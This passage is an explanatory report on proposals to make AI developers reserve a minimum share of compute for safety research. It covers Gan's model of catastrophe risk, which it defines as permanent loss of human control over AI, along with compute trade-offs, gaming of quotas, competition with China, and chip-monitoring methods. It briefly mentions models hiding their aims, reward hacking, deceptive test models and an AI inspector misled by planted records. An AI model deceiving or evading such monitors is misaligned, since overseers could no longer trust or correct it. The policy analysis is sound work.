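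Anthropic had already shown lawmakers a draft bill in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, but none to give safety research a particular share of compute. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or badly hurting over 50 people, or causing at least $1 billion in losses. A company could give safety research almost no compute and still comply with such a law until one of its models became extremely dangerous.

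### Gan's model of a larger share

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate what a larger share would achieve. In his single-author preprint, he assumes the level of danger instead of estimating it from data.

The model covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. One developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. At these shares, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets, and also rises tenfold over the period as better models help with the work.

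Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If S is the stock of knowledge, Gan multiplies the monthly risk of catastrophe by e^(−S). Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. The stock grows at a rate that depends on s, the safety share in percent:

Speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5)

The developer's learning speed is 1 at the usual safety share of 5 percent. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share to 10 percent increases the speed to 1.21, while 14.8 percent gives 1.36 and 25 percent gives 1.62. New knowledge halves the remaining danger about every eight months at the usual share, and about every six months at 14.8 percent.

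When capability research runs at full speed, half of the danger comes from time spent with models of a given capability and half from the steps to stronger ones. Slowing that research gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

Gan assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from an example in the AI Futures Project's proposal, and also tries 25 percent. In both policies below, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over the 18 months, and capability research keeps its 50 percent share.

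| Safety share | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Giving safety research more compute early works better because the resulting knowledge protects against almost all of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less from an early cut, when models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. A simpler plan gets most of the benefit. If safety's share is about 26 percent until capability is three tenths of the way to the endpoint, and then returns to 5 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 52.1 percent.

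The AI Futures Project would do the reverse, starting near 5 percent and rising to 25 percent once the rule seems to work. It would start low because nobody has tried to enforce such a rule. If Gan is right about timing, governments should test the rule at a low share before AI fully automates coding, so that the share can be high by then.

But Gan's case for spending early depends on his main calculation's assumption that better models make capability research ten times faster without making safety research any more productive. Automated alignment research could make that assumption false. A team that expected its AI agents to become much better at alignment work would have reason to save more of its compute for later. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive over the period before the best plan could raise safety compute relative to the compute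 customers get. That seems plausible if agents take over most of the work.

The results also depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had estimated a 40 percent risk under strict limits enforced by outside assessors, and Gan chose to apply that figure to a pause. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes, the risk is 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent, so a larger share achieves very little. The model cannot show which productivity assumption is closer to the truth.

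### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

The 14.8 percent in Gan's main result comes entirely from the customers' share, which falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. At that point, taking a further unit of compute from capability research would reduce danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because safety researchers would have longer to learn before each new capability arrived. But it would also delay the end of the period, when the developer no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers could then use all of those chips, they would lose so much from the delay that taking the safety compute from them directly would be better.

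If customers couldn't use more than their present 45 percent of compute, they would lose much less from delay, and the compute for safety should come from capability research. The best constant split would then be about 41 percent for capability research, 14 for safety and 45 for customers. The risk would fall to 54.8 percent, and the developer would finish 1.2 months later. The best source of compute for safety changes when customers can use about 63.5 percent of all compute at the end of the period.

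Gan finds several other things that could reverse the answer. Capability research should pay, however much compute customers can use, in any of these cases:

- it already takes more than 64 percent of all compute;
- progress depends only weakly on compute, with an exponent below 0.31 where he assumes 0.5 (a square root);
- customers have already given up more than about 30 percent of the value of their services, so that each further cut hurts them more.

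The compute for safety should come from customers' share when capability research takes less than 42 percent of compute or the exponent is above 0.85, even if customers could never use more than their present share. This result depends heavily on how quickly extra AI services lose value for customers, a rate that Gan also assumes.

Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 that the compute for safety should come from capability research, because at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending was for something other than paying customers. But the evidence is less clear, because free users could account for 7 points of the 73 and safety research for about 4. That would leave as little as 62 percent for capability research and internal use, just low enough to change his conclusion. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be that low.

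### Relabelling capability research as safety

A required share would give companies a reason to label capability research as safety research. Many projects serve both purposes, so a regulator would often struggle to prove that a label was wrong. The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these disputes by making companies publish the results and code of everything they run on their safety compute. A company that used this compute to find a cheaper way of training models would pay for the whole discovery and then have to share it with its competitors. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published the work.

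A strict publication rule would make a company reluctant to run safety experiments with production code it would have to reveal, so it might use older or simpler models instead. Extra compute would probably help most in confirming that a safety method works on a frontier model, and the rule would discourage that work.

The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some material, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was still published. But the more exceptions the auditors allowed, the more they would have to judge what each project was for.

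The group chose a starting share near 5 percent because that level would be acceptable even if companies used all of that compute for capability research. It also suggests an alternative in which the research stays private. Auditors would check that the work was really about safety and estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its own models.

Even full publication wouldn't stop a company from choosing the safety research that helps it sell products. It could fill its quota with work on the kinds of reward hacking that annoy customers and drop its studies of whether models hide their aims. Its official safety share would rise even as it did less of the research that most needs outside pressure. Outsiders could at least see this from the published work.

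Developers could also get around the customer minimum. A developer might sell model access to another firm, which would use the model to produce training data. The developer would then buy that data, and the compute used to produce it would count as customer use. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models.

### Whether safety researchers could use the compute

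Under a 25 percent minimum, the developer in the example would have to find safety work for another 220,000 H100e, more than seven times what its safety researchers use now. It could meet a rule that counted chips in use by running huge experiments of little value, while a rule that counted chips set aside might leave many of them idle.

Gan's formula allows for some waste, since five times the usual share makes learning only 62 percent faster. A gradual increase would help, and so would automation. The extra chips could run 22 of the frontier-scale tests described earlier at the same time, each using 10,000 H100e for a month. That would be worthwhile only if there were 22 new methods each month that deserved such a test.

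Donating compute could also help, because many researchers outside the big developers have very little. Fist and colleagues write that access to advanced AI hardware is a major bottleneck for people building tools to verify AI agreements, and that an ideal cluster for them might cost tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent about $344 million a week on compute in the first half of 2026. A quarter of that is $86 million, while safety research would get roughly $14 million a week at its July percentage. One week's difference, about $72 million, might pay for the cluster.

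Some supporters of a minimum safety share might accept wasted compute, because taking chips from capability research slows that research even if the chips are then used poorly. But reserving the same share for customers would slow it just as much, and customers would benefit from the compute.

### Losing ground to rivals

A rule for all American developers would stop them from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting safety, but it wouldn't apply in China. InfoCom reports that Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

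The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. It thinks Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. If China got too close, the government could relax the rule. The group also doubts that racing would protect the lead, since American companies can't yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models.

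A minimum safety share would use up more or less of the lead depending on where the compute comes from. In Gan's model, a share of 14.8 percent causes no delay if all of the compute is taken from serving customers. If it is taken from capability research instead, his formula gives a delay of a little over a month.

If capability research got only 5 percent of compute throughout, as in the AI Futures Project's full plan, the 18 months in Gan's model would become about 33. The group expects some safety research to advance capabilities too, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would shorten the period to about 28 months. This delay of 10 to 15 months would use up most or all of the year that Chinese developers would need, and the group says that American rules alone could gain at most a year or so.

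Nearly all of this delay comes from moving so much compute from capability research to customers. A government worried about China could leave out the customer minimum and still require a much larger safety share.

### What chip monitoring and cloud records can show

Regulators could find out fairly easily how much compute a developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their cloud providers know how many each uses. The providers can also tell training from inference, and according to research that Gan cites, monitoring the chips can verify compliance with rules about large training runs.

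Power meters might show whether chips are being used for training or inference, without anyone looking inside the machines. Fist and colleagues explain that training usually draws more power, with large peaks when many chips work in step, while inference draws less, and more evenly. Nobody knows whether this would still work if a company disguised its training as inference or tampered with the meters.

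These methods can't show what a job is for. A run that trains a deceptive model to test a detector looks much like any other run of its size. Knowing whether a job is training or inference will also become less useful as AI agents do more research. An agent designing the next model and a chatbot answering a customer both use inference, so a power meter couldn't show whether a developer had followed a rule that at least 70 percent of its compute go to serving customers. An inspector would need records of who made each request.

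Fist and colleagues describe three other methods that could catch false records:

- AI chips could securely report facts about the code they run.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of jobs and compare the results with what the company reported, much as tax inspectors check only some receipts.
- A trusted AI system could read a company's confidential records, answer only whether it had kept the rule, and then have its memory wiped.

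Rerunning a job would show whether a company ran the experiment it reported, but not whether that experiment was safety research. An AI inspector might judge that, but the company could plant material in its records to mislead the inspector. None of these methods is ready for use, and Fist and colleagues say barely 50 people in the world work on them, on some optimistic counts.

A rule within one country might not need these technical methods. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies would be enough, and that harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors. Fist and colleagues also think the threat of legal action could make domestic rules enforceable with today's technology. Auditors who can read the research plans, code and results have a much better chance of judging a project's purpose than anyone monitoring the chips. The technical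 methods would matter more for an agreement with China, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its developers' code.
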